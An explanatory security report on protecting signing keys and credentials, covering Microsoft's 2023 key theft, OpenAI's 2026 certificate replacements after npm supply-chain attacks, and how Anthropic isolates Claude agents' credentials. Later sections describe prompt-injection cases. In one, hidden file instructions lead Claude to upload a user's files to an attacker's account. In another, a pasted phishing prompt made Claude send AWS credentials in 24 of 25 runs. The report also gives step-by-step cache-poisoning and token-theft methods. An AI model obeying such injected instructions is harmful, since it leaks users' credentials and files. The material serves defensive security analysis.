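A signing key should work for as few accounts as possible. Microsoft used one key for all its consumer customers, and because of the flaw it worked for corporate customers too. The Board recommends separate keys for separate customers, which Oracle's cloud service already requires. A thief would then have to steal another key for each victim. But narrow keys depend on the same scope check that the mail system left out, so they also need a common, well-tested library to perform it.

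A key should also have a short life. Suppose an issuer switches to a new key every P = 30 days and its tokens last L = 1 hour. It can drop the old public key one hour after it last signs with it, so

longest useful life of a copied key = P + L = 30 days and 1 hour.

If a key is replaced every month, a thief who copies it at a random moment could use it for about 15 days on average. Applications still trusted Microsoft's 2016 key at least six and a half years after its creation.

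Microsoft had automated rotation, the regular replacement of keys, for its corporate system and meant to do the same for its consumer system. In the meantime it replaced consumer keys by hand, infrequently, and stopped altogether in 2021 after the manual process contributed to a major cloud outage. It had no alarm to alert staff that old keys were still in use. The Board found that continued rotation, or an alarm, would have made the 2016 key invalid by 2023.

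Rotation has limits, though, because fifteen days is enough time to read an ambassador's mail, and a thief with lasting access to the signing system can copy each new key. Rotation protects best against the case that Microsoft suspects, in which a thief uses a key years after stealing it.

Keeping a record of every token issued, and rejecting any token that isn't in it, would block forged tokens even on the day a key is stolen. Google rebuilt its sign-in system to do this wherever it can, after Chinese hackers broke into the company in 2009. Storm-0558's tokens would have failed this check because Microsoft never issued them. However, every check requires a database lookup, which gives up much of the convenience of signed tokens. The Board also notes that this defence doesn't work for outside companies' applications that rely on the issuer.

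The Board also recommends binding each token to a particular session or request, so that a thief who intercepts one cannot reuse it. This would have saved investigators time by letting them rule out stolen tokens early. On its own, it would probably not have stopped Storm-0558, because an attacker who can forge tokens can also bind them to their own session.

### How Microsoft has held its keys since

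During the incident, Microsoft replaced all its consumer signing keys and put the new ones in the key store for its corporate systems. Later changes came under the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme that Microsoft announced in November 2023. By September 2024 it was generating, storing and automatically rotating both consumer and corporate signing keys in a hardware security module service, according to Microsoft's *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024).

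Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) describes the storage as hardware modules and a Windows isolation feature. It adds that Microsoft had moved the consumer signing service to confidential virtual machines, whose memory the host cannot read, and was moving the Entra ID service too. These extra layers guard against misuse of the keys, which hardware storage alone doesn't prevent.

Microsoft reported that by November 2025 about 95% of the Entra ID signing machines had moved, and that its standard libraries were checking more than 94% of Entra ID tokens inside the company, up from 90% in April. It also said it had narrowed the scopes of sensitive keys and was checking a high share of critical tokens against a record of those it had issued.

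These improvements answer most of the Board's specific complaints, but a percentage is a poor guide to the remaining risk. If the last 5% of signing machines can use the same keys as the rest, an attacker needs to compromise only one of them. The 2022 flaw was in one mail system's code, and the other code that still checks roughly 6% of tokens could contain a similar one.

The two summaries that Microsoft published in July 2026 contain no new figures for token-signing keys. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that 98.7% of credentials meet the company's rules on isolation between environments, and sets 2029 as the goal for moving critical products to post-quantum cryptography. That goal matters for token signing because issuers have to publish their public keys, and an attacker might one day be able to compute the private keys from them.

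All of these figures come from Microsoft, and no outside reviewer appears to have published a check of how it now stores the keys. The Cyber Safety Review Board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture "inadequate", but it finished its work before Microsoft made its main changes to key storage. The Board wanted CISA to verify each year which recommended practices the big cloud companies follow, and to publish the results.

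In the same period, the security author Adam Shostack called the review a "well-earned rebuke" in the Shostack + Friends Blog's *CSRB Report on Microsoft*. Rob Joyce, who represented the NSA on the Board, was more favorable to Microsoft. Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, reported seeing "significant effort" to clear out old technology and improve basic security. He wrote in April 2024, five months before Microsoft announced that the keys were in hardware, so his comment can't be an assessment of the new arrangement.

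## Signing certificates on a build machine: OpenAI's app certificates, 2026

The key stolen from Microsoft was for signing statements about users. Software companies also hold keys for signing apps, which let a customer's computer check that an app really comes from them. They often use these keys on a build machine, a computer that turns source code into a finished app and routinely downloads and runs other people's code. OpenAI had to replace the certificates behind its apps twice in the spring of 2026 because malicious open-source packages had run on machines with access to those certificates.

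### What a signed and notarized app proves

To distribute a Mac app outside Apple's App Store, a developer generates a key pair and sends Apple the public key. Apple returns a Developer ID certificate, and the developer signs each release with the private key. According to Apple's *App code signing process in macOS*, a valid signature proves that nobody has tampered with the app since the developer built and signed it.

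The signature doesn't show that the code is harmless, so Apple adds a second check, notarization. Someone uploads the app to Apple, which scans it for known malware and issues a ticket if it finds none. By default, Gatekeeper, the part of macOS that checks downloaded apps, requires both the signature and the ticket. Developers usually attach the ticket to the app so that the check works offline, according to Apple's *Protecting against malware in macOS*.

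A thief who copied OpenAI's private key could sign a fake ChatGPT that carried OpenAI's name. Getting it notarized might not be much harder, because Apple lets anyone in the distribution chain submit an app, not only the developer who signed it. The last obstacle to notarization would be Apple's scan, which catches only malware that Apple already knows about. The thief would still have to lure people into downloading the fake. A fake copy of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would be especially useful to the thief because its users expect it to read their source code and run commands.

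### Revocation and the apps people already have

Apps signed with a Developer ID certificate keep working after the certificate expires. The Eclectic Light Company's *Is that signing certificate still valid?* (2026) explains that each signature includes a trusted timestamp, and macOS accepts the app if the certificate was valid at that time and has not been revoked since.

Apple's pages differ on what revoking a certificate does to an app that is already installed. According to *Developer ID certificates*, the app will no longer launch. *Certificates overview* mentions only that people can no longer install it. It is safer to assume that the app won't launch. In 2020 a developer whose certificate Apple had revoked found that even a long-installed app would not open, according to *Apple Remote-Kills Long-time Developer’s Apps* on Michael Tsai's blog.

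Revoking the certificate affects genuine and fake apps alike, because the same key signed both. Quinn, an engineer in Apple's developer support, described revocation in the forum thread *Certificate Revocation Impact* as an extreme measure for cases where someone has compromised the private key. Apple can also issue a revocation ticket that blocks one particular malicious app, but only after it has found the app. Neither measure recovers anything a fake app has already stolen.

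### Axios: a backdoor inside the signing job

On 31 March 2026 attackers took over the account of a maintainer of Axios, a widely used JavaScript library for making web requests, and published two malicious versions on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. Both pulled in an extra package that installed a backdoor on Windows, macOS and Linux. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Revokes macOS App Certificate* (2026) reports that Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group it tracks as UNC1069.

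OpenAI signs its Mac apps in an automated job on GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's build steps on a machine set up for the purpose. That day the job downloaded and ran one of the poisoned versions, Axios 1.14.1. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), the job had access to the certificate and notarization material for ChatGPT Desktop, Codex, the Codex command-line tool and the Atlas browser. (OpenAI's "certificate" includes the private key.)

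OpenAI traced the problem to two settings. The job identified an outside component by a floating tag instead of the fingerprint of one exact version, so the code behind the tag could change without anyone at OpenAI changing the job. The job also had no minimum release age, which would have made the package manager ignore versions published too recently for anyone to have examined them.

OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not stolen the certificate, based on when the malware ran, when the job received the certificate, and the order of the job's steps. It did not publish the timeline, so outsiders can't check this reasoning. The conclusion also depends on how this particular malware behaved. A different backdoor could have stayed on the machine until the key arrived and then stolen it.

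OpenAI replaced the certificate anyway. That was sensible, because a thief can use a copied key long afterwards without leaving a trace in its owner's logs, as the Microsoft case showed. OpenAI had one record that a thief could not edit, Apple's list of notarizations. It checked every notarization made with the old certificate and found only ones it expected.

OpenAI then rebuilt its Mac apps with a new certificate and worked with Apple to stop new notarizations under the old one. It delayed full revocation until 8 May, four weeks after its notice, because revoking at once might have blocked people from installing or first opening genuine copies. Until then, macOS would block a newly signed fake by default because it lacked a notarization ticket, though a user could still override the warning. OpenAI said it would revoke the certificate earlier if it saw any misuse.

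### TanStack: signing keys in source code repositories

Three days after that deadline, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of libraries for building web apps. According to TanStack's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), they did this between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC on 11 May. Installing any of these versions ran a program that searched the computer for cloud credentials, GitHub and npm tokens, and SSH private keys, and sent what it found through an encrypted messaging network. The program also looked up the packages that the victim maintained and republished them with the same malware. The worm reached more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

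Two OpenAI employees' devices were among those infected in the TanStack npm supply chain attack. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the attackers accessed some of the internal source code repositories the two employees could open, and took "limited credential material" from those repositories. OpenAI found no theft of other code or information.

Those repositories held signing certificates for OpenAI's products, and OpenAI listed its signing keys for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android as affected. It did not explicitly say that the thieves had taken those keys, but it replaced the certificates on all four platforms and re-signed every app. Mac users had until 12 June to update. The previous Mac certificate had been invalid since 8 May, so the one OpenAI was withdrawing must have been its replacement, only weeks old.

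The keys were less well protected than in March. The Axios malware had to be running in one particular job at the right moment, whereas the TanStack malware only had to reach the computer of someone with access to the right repositories. The attackers may have used a stolen GitHub token, which often gives access to everything its owner can read, but OpenAI hasn't said how they reached the repositories.

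After the Axios attack, OpenAI had begun rolling out protections that included a minimum release age, but the two devices had not received them yet. TanStack's advisory appeared less than five hours after the first malicious version, so a one-day minimum would probably have been enough. Google's threat researchers expect other groups to copy the tactics of recent open-source attacks for years (Google Cloud, 2026).

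### An identity that lasts for one build

A project can avoid storing a signing key at all. The build service vouches for each job as it runs, and the job uses that to get a key that is useful for only a few minutes. With GitHub Actions and Sigstore, an open-source signing project, it works roughly like this:

1. GitHub gives the running job a signed token that names the repository, the workflow (the script of build steps) and the branch. This is the same kind of token that a sign-in service issues for a user, but here it identifies a job.
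2. The job makes a fresh key pair and sends the public half, with the token, to Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that lasts about ten minutes.
3. The job signs its output and throws the private key away. A public log records the signature, so that anyone can later confirm that it dates from those ten minutes.

npm accepts the same kind of token in place of a publishing password, an arrangement it calls trusted publishing. It also attaches provenance to the package, which is a signed statement of the repository, workflow and build service that produced it.

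Someone who broke into a project's repositories would find no signing key there, and a key copied from a finished job would be useless. But OpenAI couldn't have just switched its Mac apps to this system, because Apple's own authority issues the certificates that Gatekeeper accepts. Apple's closest equivalent is cloud signing, in which Apple stores the key. *The Care and Feeding of Developer ID* (2023) on Michael Tsai's blog quotes Quinn's description of it.

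### How the TanStack attackers got valid provenance

TanStack already published its packages with short-lived identities. According to traeai's *Postmortem*, a repost of TanStack's own account, the attackers got in by taking over a genuine release job, not by stealing npm tokens.

*Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) sets out the steps. It is a post from the project that maintains SLSA, a graded set of requirements for trustworthy software builds.

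1. The attackers proposed a code change from their own copy of the repository. One of TanStack's workflows was set up to run such proposals with the trusted repository's own permissions, so it ran their code.
2. That code planted malicious files in a cache of downloaded packages that different workflows shared.
3. When the real release workflow next ran, it loaded the poisoned cache. The attackers' code was now inside a job that was allowed to request an identity token. It read the token out of the build program's memory and published straight to npm, skipping the workflow's own rules about when to publish.

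The malicious packages carried valid provenance that correctly named the repository, workflow and build service. Checking that TanStack's release workflow had built a package would therefore not have revealed the malware.

While a job runs on a compromised build host, anyone who steals the job's short-lived identity can use it. The short lifetime didn't stop the attackers, who needed only six minutes. They also collected longer-lived credentials from everyone who installed the packages.

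The SLSA project disputes reports that the packages met its Build Level 3. It rates npm's built-in provenance at Level 2, which requires a hosted build service and authenticated provenance. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another. One build must not be able to poison a cache that another uses, and no build may reach the key that signs provenance. The project has an interest in defending its standard, but the distinction matters here because the attack depended on the shared cache.

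Even at Level 3, malicious code that gets into the build some other way, such as through a poisoned dependency, could have its output signed, with accurate provenance. The attacker could no longer copy the signing identity but could still misuse it. The SLSA project accepts that an attacker with full control of the code inside a trusted build can produce provenance that passes every check.

Other evidence could have exposed the attack. Both workflow runs that published malicious packages failed, because TanStack's own tests caught a problem after the packages were published. The SLSA project estimates that an alert for packages published by failed runs would have gone off within minutes. Independent rebuilders, who build the same source code on their own machines, would not have used the poisoned cache. If the build is reproducible, meaning it always gives identical output, comparing their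 copy with the published one would reveal the difference.

### The hardware rule, and what it would have changed

The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate authorities and companies whose software relies on certificates, sets rules for publicly trusted code-signing certificates. Until 2023, developers could generate the key for an ordinary code-signing certificate in software, which made the key easy to pass around, according to Entrust's *CA/Browser Forum Updates Requirements for Code Signing Certificate Private Keys* (2022). Only "extended validation" certificates had stricter requirements.

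CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot CSC-13* (2022) requires developers to generate and keep a code-signing key in a hardware module certified to at least FIPS 140-2 Level 2 or Common Criteria EAL 4+, two established standards for security devices. A cloud service that keeps the key in such hardware also qualifies. Certificate authorities must verify that the key is held this way. The ballot also withdrew an earlier allowance for generating keys in a TPM, the security chip built into many computers. Seven certificate authorities voted for it, along with Microsoft, the only software maker to vote. A second ballot in September (CA/Browser Forum, 2022) set the start date at 1 June 2023. The rule applies to certificates issued from that day, according to DigiCert's *New private key storage requirement for standard code signing certificates*.

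It doesn't seem to have covered the certificates at the centre of both incidents. Apple issues Developer ID certificates from its own authority, according to its *Developer ID Intermediate Certificate Updates*, and its instructions have developers install them in the Mac's ordinary keychain. Hardware storage is optional, though Apple's *Signing code with a hardware-based code-signing identity* recommends it for a developer's most valuable keys and shows how to use a YubiKey, a small USB security key.

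OpenAI counted its Windows signing key among those affected, which is more puzzling. If OpenAI got the certificate from a public authority after the rule took effect, the private key should have been in hardware, where nobody could copy it from a repository. The certificate may have been an older one, or the repositories may have held a login for a cloud signing service instead of the key itself. OpenAI hasn't said, but replacing the certificate would be sensible either way.

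If all the keys had been in hardware, the TanStack malware could not have stolen them from the two employees' repositories. At worst, it could have stolen a login for the signing service, which OpenAI could cancel without revoking the certificate.

Keeping the signing keys in hardware would have helped less against the Axios malware. The malware was running inside a job whose purpose was to get apps signed, so it could have had the hardware sign a fake app. Requiring separate approval for each release would make this harder, if the approver can see what the hardware is about to sign.

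Holding the key in hardware would still have changed the aftermath. OpenAI had to replace the certificate because it couldn't be sure the malware hadn't copied the key. If the key had been stored in a device it could not leave, OpenAI could have compared the device's log of signatures with its list of releases. If the two matched, it could have kept the certificate, and Mac users would not have needed to update by 8 May.

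## Keys kept outside the virtual machine: how Anthropic's Claude products hold credentials

In both of OpenAI's incidents, outsiders' code ran where it had a path to signing keys. AI agents routinely recreate that situation, because much of their job is running code that nobody has checked. One answer is to let the agent's machine run anything and keep every valuable credential somewhere else. Anthropic has built three products this way: Claude Code, a coding agent; Managed Agents, a hosted service for companies that build their own agents; and Cowork, an assistant for office work.

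### Four degrees of separation

A key can be kept at one of four distances from the code an agent runs. The closest is in the same process (running program), where any loaded code can read the key and a bug that leaks the program's memory can expose it.

The next step away from the agent is to keep the key in a separate process under its own user account, though root can still read it there. An ordinary user can sometimes become root through a flaw in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which every program on the machine calls directly. Containers, which give a program its own view of the files and the network, share the host's kernel and so have the same weakness. Anthropic suggests adding gVisor when a container runs untrusted code. gVisor itself handles most of the container's requests to the kernel, so an attacker has to defeat gVisor before getting much access to the host's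 kernel.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, and root there controls only that kernel. The hypervisor and the processor together enforce this limit. Suppose the guest has 4 GB of memory, which its kernel sees as addresses from 0 to 4 GB. The hypervisor keeps a table that maps those addresses to the host's real memory, say between 20 and 24 GB, and the processor uses this table every time the guest accesses memory. If the host's credential store is at 9 GB, no guest address maps to it, so root in the guest can't read that memory. The table is also outside the guest's range, so root can't edit it either.

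The guest's disk and network card are simulated too. Root in the guest therefore can't read the host's memory, other guests' memory, or any host file outside the folders shared with the guest. But the guest usually needs some links to the outside, such as a shared folder or a network connection, and an attacker will concentrate on those.

The designer can limit the number of these links. Firecracker, a hypervisor built for small, short-lived virtual machines, leaves out most of the simulated devices that ordinary hypervisors offer. In a setup Anthropic describes, the guest has no network card, only a direct channel to a proxy on the host. The proxy controls what may go out and adds the credentials. The virtual machine starts in under 125 milliseconds, so an agent can have a fresh one for each task.

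The greatest distance is another physical machine, which shares no processor, memory or hypervisor with the agent.

### Docker Sandboxes: a key the guest can use but not read

Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in isolated environments on a developer's computer, lets an agent use a key without being able to read it. It does this through an SSH agent, which is not an AI agent but a small program that holds the user's private keys in memory. SSH is the usual protocol for logging in to remote servers. The SSH agent accepts requests through a socket, a local connection point. Other programs can request a list of its public keys or a signature on some bytes, but the protocol has no request for reading a private key.

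Docker connects that socket to the sandbox and leaves the SSH agent on the host. When the AI agent makes a commit, Git inside the sandbox sends a fingerprint of the commit text through the socket, and the SSH agent signs it and returns the signature. Programs in the sandbox can request signatures but "can't read or copy a private key", according to Docker's *Manage credentials*.

The SSH agent is a signing oracle, and it normally cannot tell a commit the owner wanted from a backdoor. It may also sign logins, because developers often use one key for both commits and logins, and SSH logins with a key require a signature over data from the connection. Docker applies the sandbox's network rules to outgoing SSH connections, but an attacker with any channel into the sandbox could open the connection from another computer and use the sandbox only to get the signature. A developer can prevent this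 by loading a key registered only for signing commits, but has to think of this in advance because Docker turns agent forwarding on by default.

After an attack the owner would have to find the commits signed in the meantime, but wouldn't have to replace the key.

### Placeholders for bearer secrets

A program can't use a bearer secret without sending it, so Docker gives the sandbox a dummy value. When a request leaves the sandbox, a proxy on the host looks up the real key in the operating system's keychain and replaces the dummy with it.

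The proxy can do this only if it can read the request. Web traffic is normally encrypted between the client and the service, so the proxy has to decrypt it, make the change and encrypt it again. The sandbox must therefore trust a certificate authority that belongs to the proxy. Anthropic notes that managing these certificates takes extra work and that some programs ignore proxy settings.

A service can expose the key to the virtual machine by repeating it in a reply, for instance in an error message that quotes the request. For secrets that users define themselves, Docker's proxy searches replies for the key, including in common encodings, and masks it. Docker warns that the proxy can't recognise every form of the key a service might return.

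OpenAI uses the same design for its hosted sandboxes. Cursor, another coding tool, gives weaker protection to the secrets its users supply. According to Cursor's *Secrets & Network*, its cloud agents' virtual machines load these secrets as ordinary environment variables, and Cursor redacts them from the agent's transcript and commits. This hides the values from the model but not from code running in the machine. Cursor is more careful with its own signing key, an Ed25519 key backed by an HSM, which it uses to sign every cloud agent's commits.

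### Claude Code on the web: a proxy for Git

Claude Code can run on a developer's own computer or in a virtual machine on Anthropic's servers. The cloud version needs access to the user's repositories on GitHub. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced the design, which keeps Git credentials and signing keys out of the machine where Claude works. A push, the operation that sends new commits to GitHub, goes like this:

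1. The session starts in a fresh virtual machine with a copy of the repository. Git inside it has a short-lived credential that is good only for this session.
2. Claude pushes its commits, and Git sends them to Anthropic's proxy with the session credential.
3. The proxy verifies the credential and checks what the push would do.
4. If the push is acceptable, the proxy swaps the session credential for the user's real GitHub token and forwards the request.
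5. GitHub applies its own rules to that token and accepts or rejects the push.

The check in step 3 is looser now than it was at launch. In October 2025, Anthropic's example of the check was making sure that a push went only to the branch (a line of development within a repository) set for the session. The proxy now refuses to delete branches or push anything other than a branch, but Anthropic says it "doesn't limit which branches a push can update". Users who want that limit have to set it on GitHub.

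GitHub applies the user's own permissions when a session pushes code. Anthropic warns that a branch rule won't stop a session if the connected access can bypass it, and repository owners often have that privilege. If an owner connects such an account, a hidden instruction in a bug report could put code straight on the main branch, and some projects release whatever code reaches that branch.

The proxy serves GitHub's API only for repositories attached to the session and blocks GitHub's more flexible query interface entirely. For other services, users can store "network secrets", which Anthropic attaches to requests after they leave the virtual machine. The secrets apply to every session in the same environment, whoever started it. Archiving the environment doesn't withdraw them from sessions already running, so the user has to delete the secrets to do that.

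One product feature lets Claude answer review comments on GitHub under the user's name. Anthropic points out that in some projects a comment can trigger a deployment, so an attacker who influences what Claude writes in those comments may be able to change live systems without pushing code.

### Managed Agents: a vault for tools

Managed Agents originally kept Claude's control program, the code Claude wrote, and the credentials in one container. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that an attacker using prompt injection only had to convince Claude to read its own environment. With the stolen tokens, the attacker could start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic considered limiting what the tokens could do, but thought this would rely on assumptions about what Claude couldn't do with a limited token, which become less reliable as the models improve. Instead, it moved the control program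 out of the container and put the tokens where the sandbox couldn't reach them.

Tool credentials now sit in a vault, an encrypted store that the customer fills in advance. For example, a company's vault might hold the credentials its agent uses to post to Slack for an employee.

1. The company stores Alice's Slack token in a vault. The token is tied to the address of Slack's tool server.
2. When the company starts a session for Alice, it names her vault.
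3. Claude asks to use the Slack tool. The request goes to a proxy, along with a token that identifies the session.
4. The proxy fetches Alice's credential from the vault, calls Slack and returns the result.

Neither the sandbox nor the control program handles Alice's token. When a command-line program expects a key in an environment variable, the sandbox holds only a placeholder, and the real key is added at the network boundary to requests for domains the customer has allowed, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*.

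The vault also protects against some attacks by people with legitimate access. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes the secrets as write-only, meaning nobody can read them back. The customer can't change the server address on a stored credential either. Otherwise, an intruder could point Alice's credential at their own server and collect the token when the proxy used it.

But anyone with an API key for the same workspace can start a session that uses Alice's vault. A thief with that key couldn't copy Alice's Slack token, but could have an agent read and write in Slack as Alice. The API key is an ordinary bearer secret, and the company has to store it somewhere. The vault limits the damage mainly by making access easy to end, because deleting or replacing a credential also takes effect in running sessions.

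Git tokens work differently. Anthropic uses the repository's token to copy the repository when the sandbox starts, then wires the token "into the local git remote", the setting that tells Git where to push. In a standard Git installation, that setting is in a file that root can read. Anthropic says the agent never handles the token, but that could be true even if the token were in such a file, as long as Claude didn't read it. Anthropic's description doesn't give enough detail to tell whether root could find the token.

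### Cowork: a keychain on the host and a token in the guest

Most Cowork users aren't programmers, so Anthropic didn't want to rely on them to judge whether a command was safe. Even Claude Code's users approved about 93% of permission requests. The first version of Cowork therefore ran in a full virtual machine on the user's computer, using the hypervisors built into macOS and Windows. On the host, it could access only the folder the user had chosen and Claude's settings folder.

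The user's credentials stayed in the host's keychain. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the virtual machine got a session token with reduced powers, which Anthropic could revoke without logging the user out. Of the six mechanisms that isolated the virtual machine, two worked from outside its kernel, so they would hold even if Claude gained root. Anthropic kept the other four simple.

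At first the agent loop, the program that passes messages between the user, the model and its tools, also ran inside the virtual machine. Whenever the machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and couldn't help the user find out why. Anthropic moved the loop onto the host and left code execution in the virtual machine. It also moved out the local tool servers, small programs that connect Claude to other software, because they were hard to audit inside the virtual machine and some needed to reach databases on the host.

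Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal, since the hypervisor still confines the code that Claude runs. That is reasonable for code, but the loop also reads and writes files and fetches web pages itself. On the host, a permission system inside the application limits those actions instead of the hypervisor. Anthropic itself pointed out an advantage of the original arrangement, in which no program outside the guest had the authority to grant Claude an exception.

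Most new Cowork sessions now run by default in temporary sandboxes on Anthropic's servers instead of on the user's computer, and the agent loop again runs in the same sandbox as the code, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*. The only credentials in the sandbox are session tokens that expire within hours. Anthropic's servers call connected services such as email, so the tokens for those services stay outside the sandbox. On the personal plans, only tasks that began on the user's computer before 6 October 2026 still run there.

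### What root in the guest can still do

Anthropic assumes that someone will get root in a guest virtual machine. A researcher opened a root shell in Claude Tag, the company's assistant for Slack, and reported it as a flaw. According to derivai's *Inside Claude Tag for Slack*, Anthropic replied that this was working as designed because the security boundary is the edge of the virtual machine.

| Design | Where the real credential lies | What the guest gets | What ends the access |
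|---|---|---|---|
| Docker's forwarded SSH agent | The SSH agent on the host | A socket for requesting signatures | Closing the socket |
| Claude Code on the web | Anthropic's servers | A session credential for Git | Expiry of the session credential |
| Managed Agents, for tools | The vault | Calls through a proxy, or a placeholder | Deleting the credential from the vault |
| Cowork on the user's computer | The host's keychain | A session token | Revoking the session token |

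If the boundary holds, an attacker with root in any of these virtual machines can't copy the credential in the second column. The attacker can use everything in the third column and do whatever the session token allows. If the service accepts that token from any machine, the attacker can also copy it out and keep using it until it expires or someone revokes it. With Claude Code on the web, the attacker can push commits to any branch the user's GitHub account can update, and GitHub will attribute the push to the user.

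Root can also read, alter or delete the files in a shared folder. The user can restrict this by having Cowork mount the folder as read-only, or as writable with deletion blocked. Even with deletion blocked, root can still overwrite a spreadsheet with wrong numbers.

An attack can also spread out of the guest through a shared folder. An attacker might plant a file containing instructions that Claude reads at the start of every later session, so the attack would resume after the user deletes the guest. If the host runs a program stored in the shared folder, an attacker in the guest can replace that program and run their own code on the host. Docker tells users to keep the helper programs that fetch their secrets outside any folder a sandbox can write to.

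### Claude sent out AWS credentials in 24 of 25 runs

In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic ran a phishing exercise against a colleague. The email looked like a routine request for help and included a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt had instructions to read the file where Amazon's cloud tools store credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The colleague ran the prompt. Anthropic then tried it 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

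The figure measures how reliably one well-made prompt worked, not how often people fall for such emails. But it shows that the model's training gave almost no protection here. Claude's defences against prompt injection are meant to catch instructions that don't come from the user, and these came from the user. Anthropic thinks a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

Anthropic's remedy is to restrict what the machine allows. A network rule that blocks unknown destinations would have stopped the upload regardless of how Claude responded to the request, and a rule that blocks access to the credentials folder would have left no credentials to send. Claude Code's optional sandbox blocks network access by default but lets programs read files, so it protects credentials mainly through the network rule.

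In this exercise, Claude was working on the employee's own machine, and the credentials were in a plain file, as OpenClaw's were. If the file had held a placeholder and a proxy had held the real key, the attacker would have received a useless string even if Claude had obeyed the whole prompt.

The lesson also applied to the investigation itself. When the researchers posted the working prompt in Anthropic's internal Slack, someone noticed that some of the company's agents read Slack. They added a marker to the thread so they could tell if an agent picked up the prompt.

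### An upload to an approved address

An outside researcher found a way to leak files from Cowork despite its network rules. Cowork has to reach Anthropic's servers to work, so the proxy that filtered its traffic allowed connections to them. In the attack, a file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the attacker's key to upload them through Anthropic's Files API, a service for storing documents. The proxy checked only the destination, which was approved, so the files reached the attacker's account.

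None of the user's credentials leaked, and the virtual machine worked as designed. The attacker had supplied their own credential, and a system built to guard the user's keys doesn't cover that case. Anthropic now treats approving an address as allowing everything that can be done through it. Cursor similarly warns its users that, for Amazon's storage service, approving one exact address allows uploads to one store, while approving a wildcard allows uploads to every store in that region, including an attacker's.

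Anthropic fixed the leak by adding a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that inspects traffic to Anthropic's servers. It passes only requests with the session token issued to that machine, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also strips out a way of making Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's.

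The fix should work against the original attack, in which hidden instructions misled Claude. It looks weaker against an attacker with root, who controls every program in the guest, including the inner proxy. If the outer filter still checks only the destination, that attacker could bypass the inner proxy and upload with their own key as before. A check outside the guest would be stronger, but it would have to match each token to its machine. Anthropic says all traffic from cloud sessions passes through a proxy that the sandbox can't reconfigure or bypass. That removes the weakness if this outer proxy also checks whose key each request carries.

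### How far to trust the hypervisor

Anthropic reports that the hypervisor and the other standard isolation tools were dependable but that its own filtering proxy failed. It concludes that mature components, which attackers have tested for years, deserve more trust than anything a company writes for itself.

But even mature hypervisors have flaws that let attackers get from a guest to the host. In March 2025 Broadcom patched flaws of this kind in its VMware products that attackers were already using. Such flaws are often in the code that simulates devices, because that code runs outside the guest and has to process whatever the guest sends it. An attacker usually needs root in the guest first, and security planning for an AI-facing host starts by assuming the attacker has it.

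The host's configuration can also let the guest escape. In July 2026 the company Accomplish AI showed that root in Cowork's local virtual machine on a Mac could reach SSH keys and cloud credentials across the host, because the host shared far more of its disk with the guest than the user's chosen folder. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, Anthropic closed the report without a direct fix. The next version ran in the cloud by default, which avoids the problem for most users, but those who still ran Cowork locally remained exposed unless they tightened the settings themselves.

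That finding undercuts the description of Cowork's guest as a machine that could access only two folders on the host. It doesn't refute the design, since a host that shared only those folders would have been safe from this attack. But few users could have checked what their computer was sharing.

Keeping the key on a separate physical machine protects it from this kind of failure. If a company keeps its release-signing key on a small server used for nothing else, an attacker who escapes from the agent's virtual machine gains the host and any credentials on it, but still has to break into the server through the requests it accepts. If the server accepts only requests to sign a fingerprint, there is little to attack. The company can also put a rate limit and a log on the server, where an attacker with root on the agent's host can't change them.

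A separate signing server is another machine to buy, patch and keep online, and it adds a network delay to each signature. For a key that signs software for thousands of customers, that is a small burden compared with replacing certificates on every platform, as OpenAI had to. The server won't stop misuse, because it signs whatever an authorised caller submits, and its administrators can still copy a key held in software. An enclave addresses the copying problem by keeping the key from the host itself.

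Moving Cowork and Claude Code to the cloud has some of the same effect. The user's GitHub token is on Anthropic's servers, so an attacker who escapes the session's virtual machine doesn't reach the user's computer and may not reach the token either. But Anthropic then holds many customers' tokens in one place, and a break-in there could give an attacker far more access than a break-in on a single laptop, as the theft of Microsoft's consumer signing key did.

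### What security software can't see

Isolation also makes it harder for companies to monitor for attacks. Many companies run endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which watches the programs on employees' computers for signs of an attack. When companies evaluated Cowork, their security teams asked why their EDR couldn't see inside it. The hypervisor that confines Claude also blocks the EDR, so the whole virtual machine looks like one opaque process. The EDR can't monitor cloud sessions either, because they don't run on the company's computers.

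Anthropic lets administrators export event logs instead, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. A company that must be able to inspect every machine its staff use may therefore have to reject Cowork. The logs also vary in value, because the virtual machine's root user can edit any record made inside it but not those made by a proxy outside it.

Even an intact log may not reveal misuse. Anthropic notes that if hidden instructions lead Claude to send data out through a permitted tool, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. Anthropic therefore prefers to scan tool results before Claude reads them, although scanning adds delay and misses some attacks.

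## Keys that never left the hardware: DigiNotar 2011 and Bybit 2025

A hardware security module (HSM) is meant to stop even a signing server's administrators from copying the key. Attackers have still obtained signatures from keys held in hardware. In 2011 an intruder used the HSMs of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, to sign hundreds of false website certificates. In 2025 North Korean hackers took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, whose staff approved payments on hardware wallets. No investigator has reported that the attackers copied a key in either case.

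### How an HSM makes and guards a key

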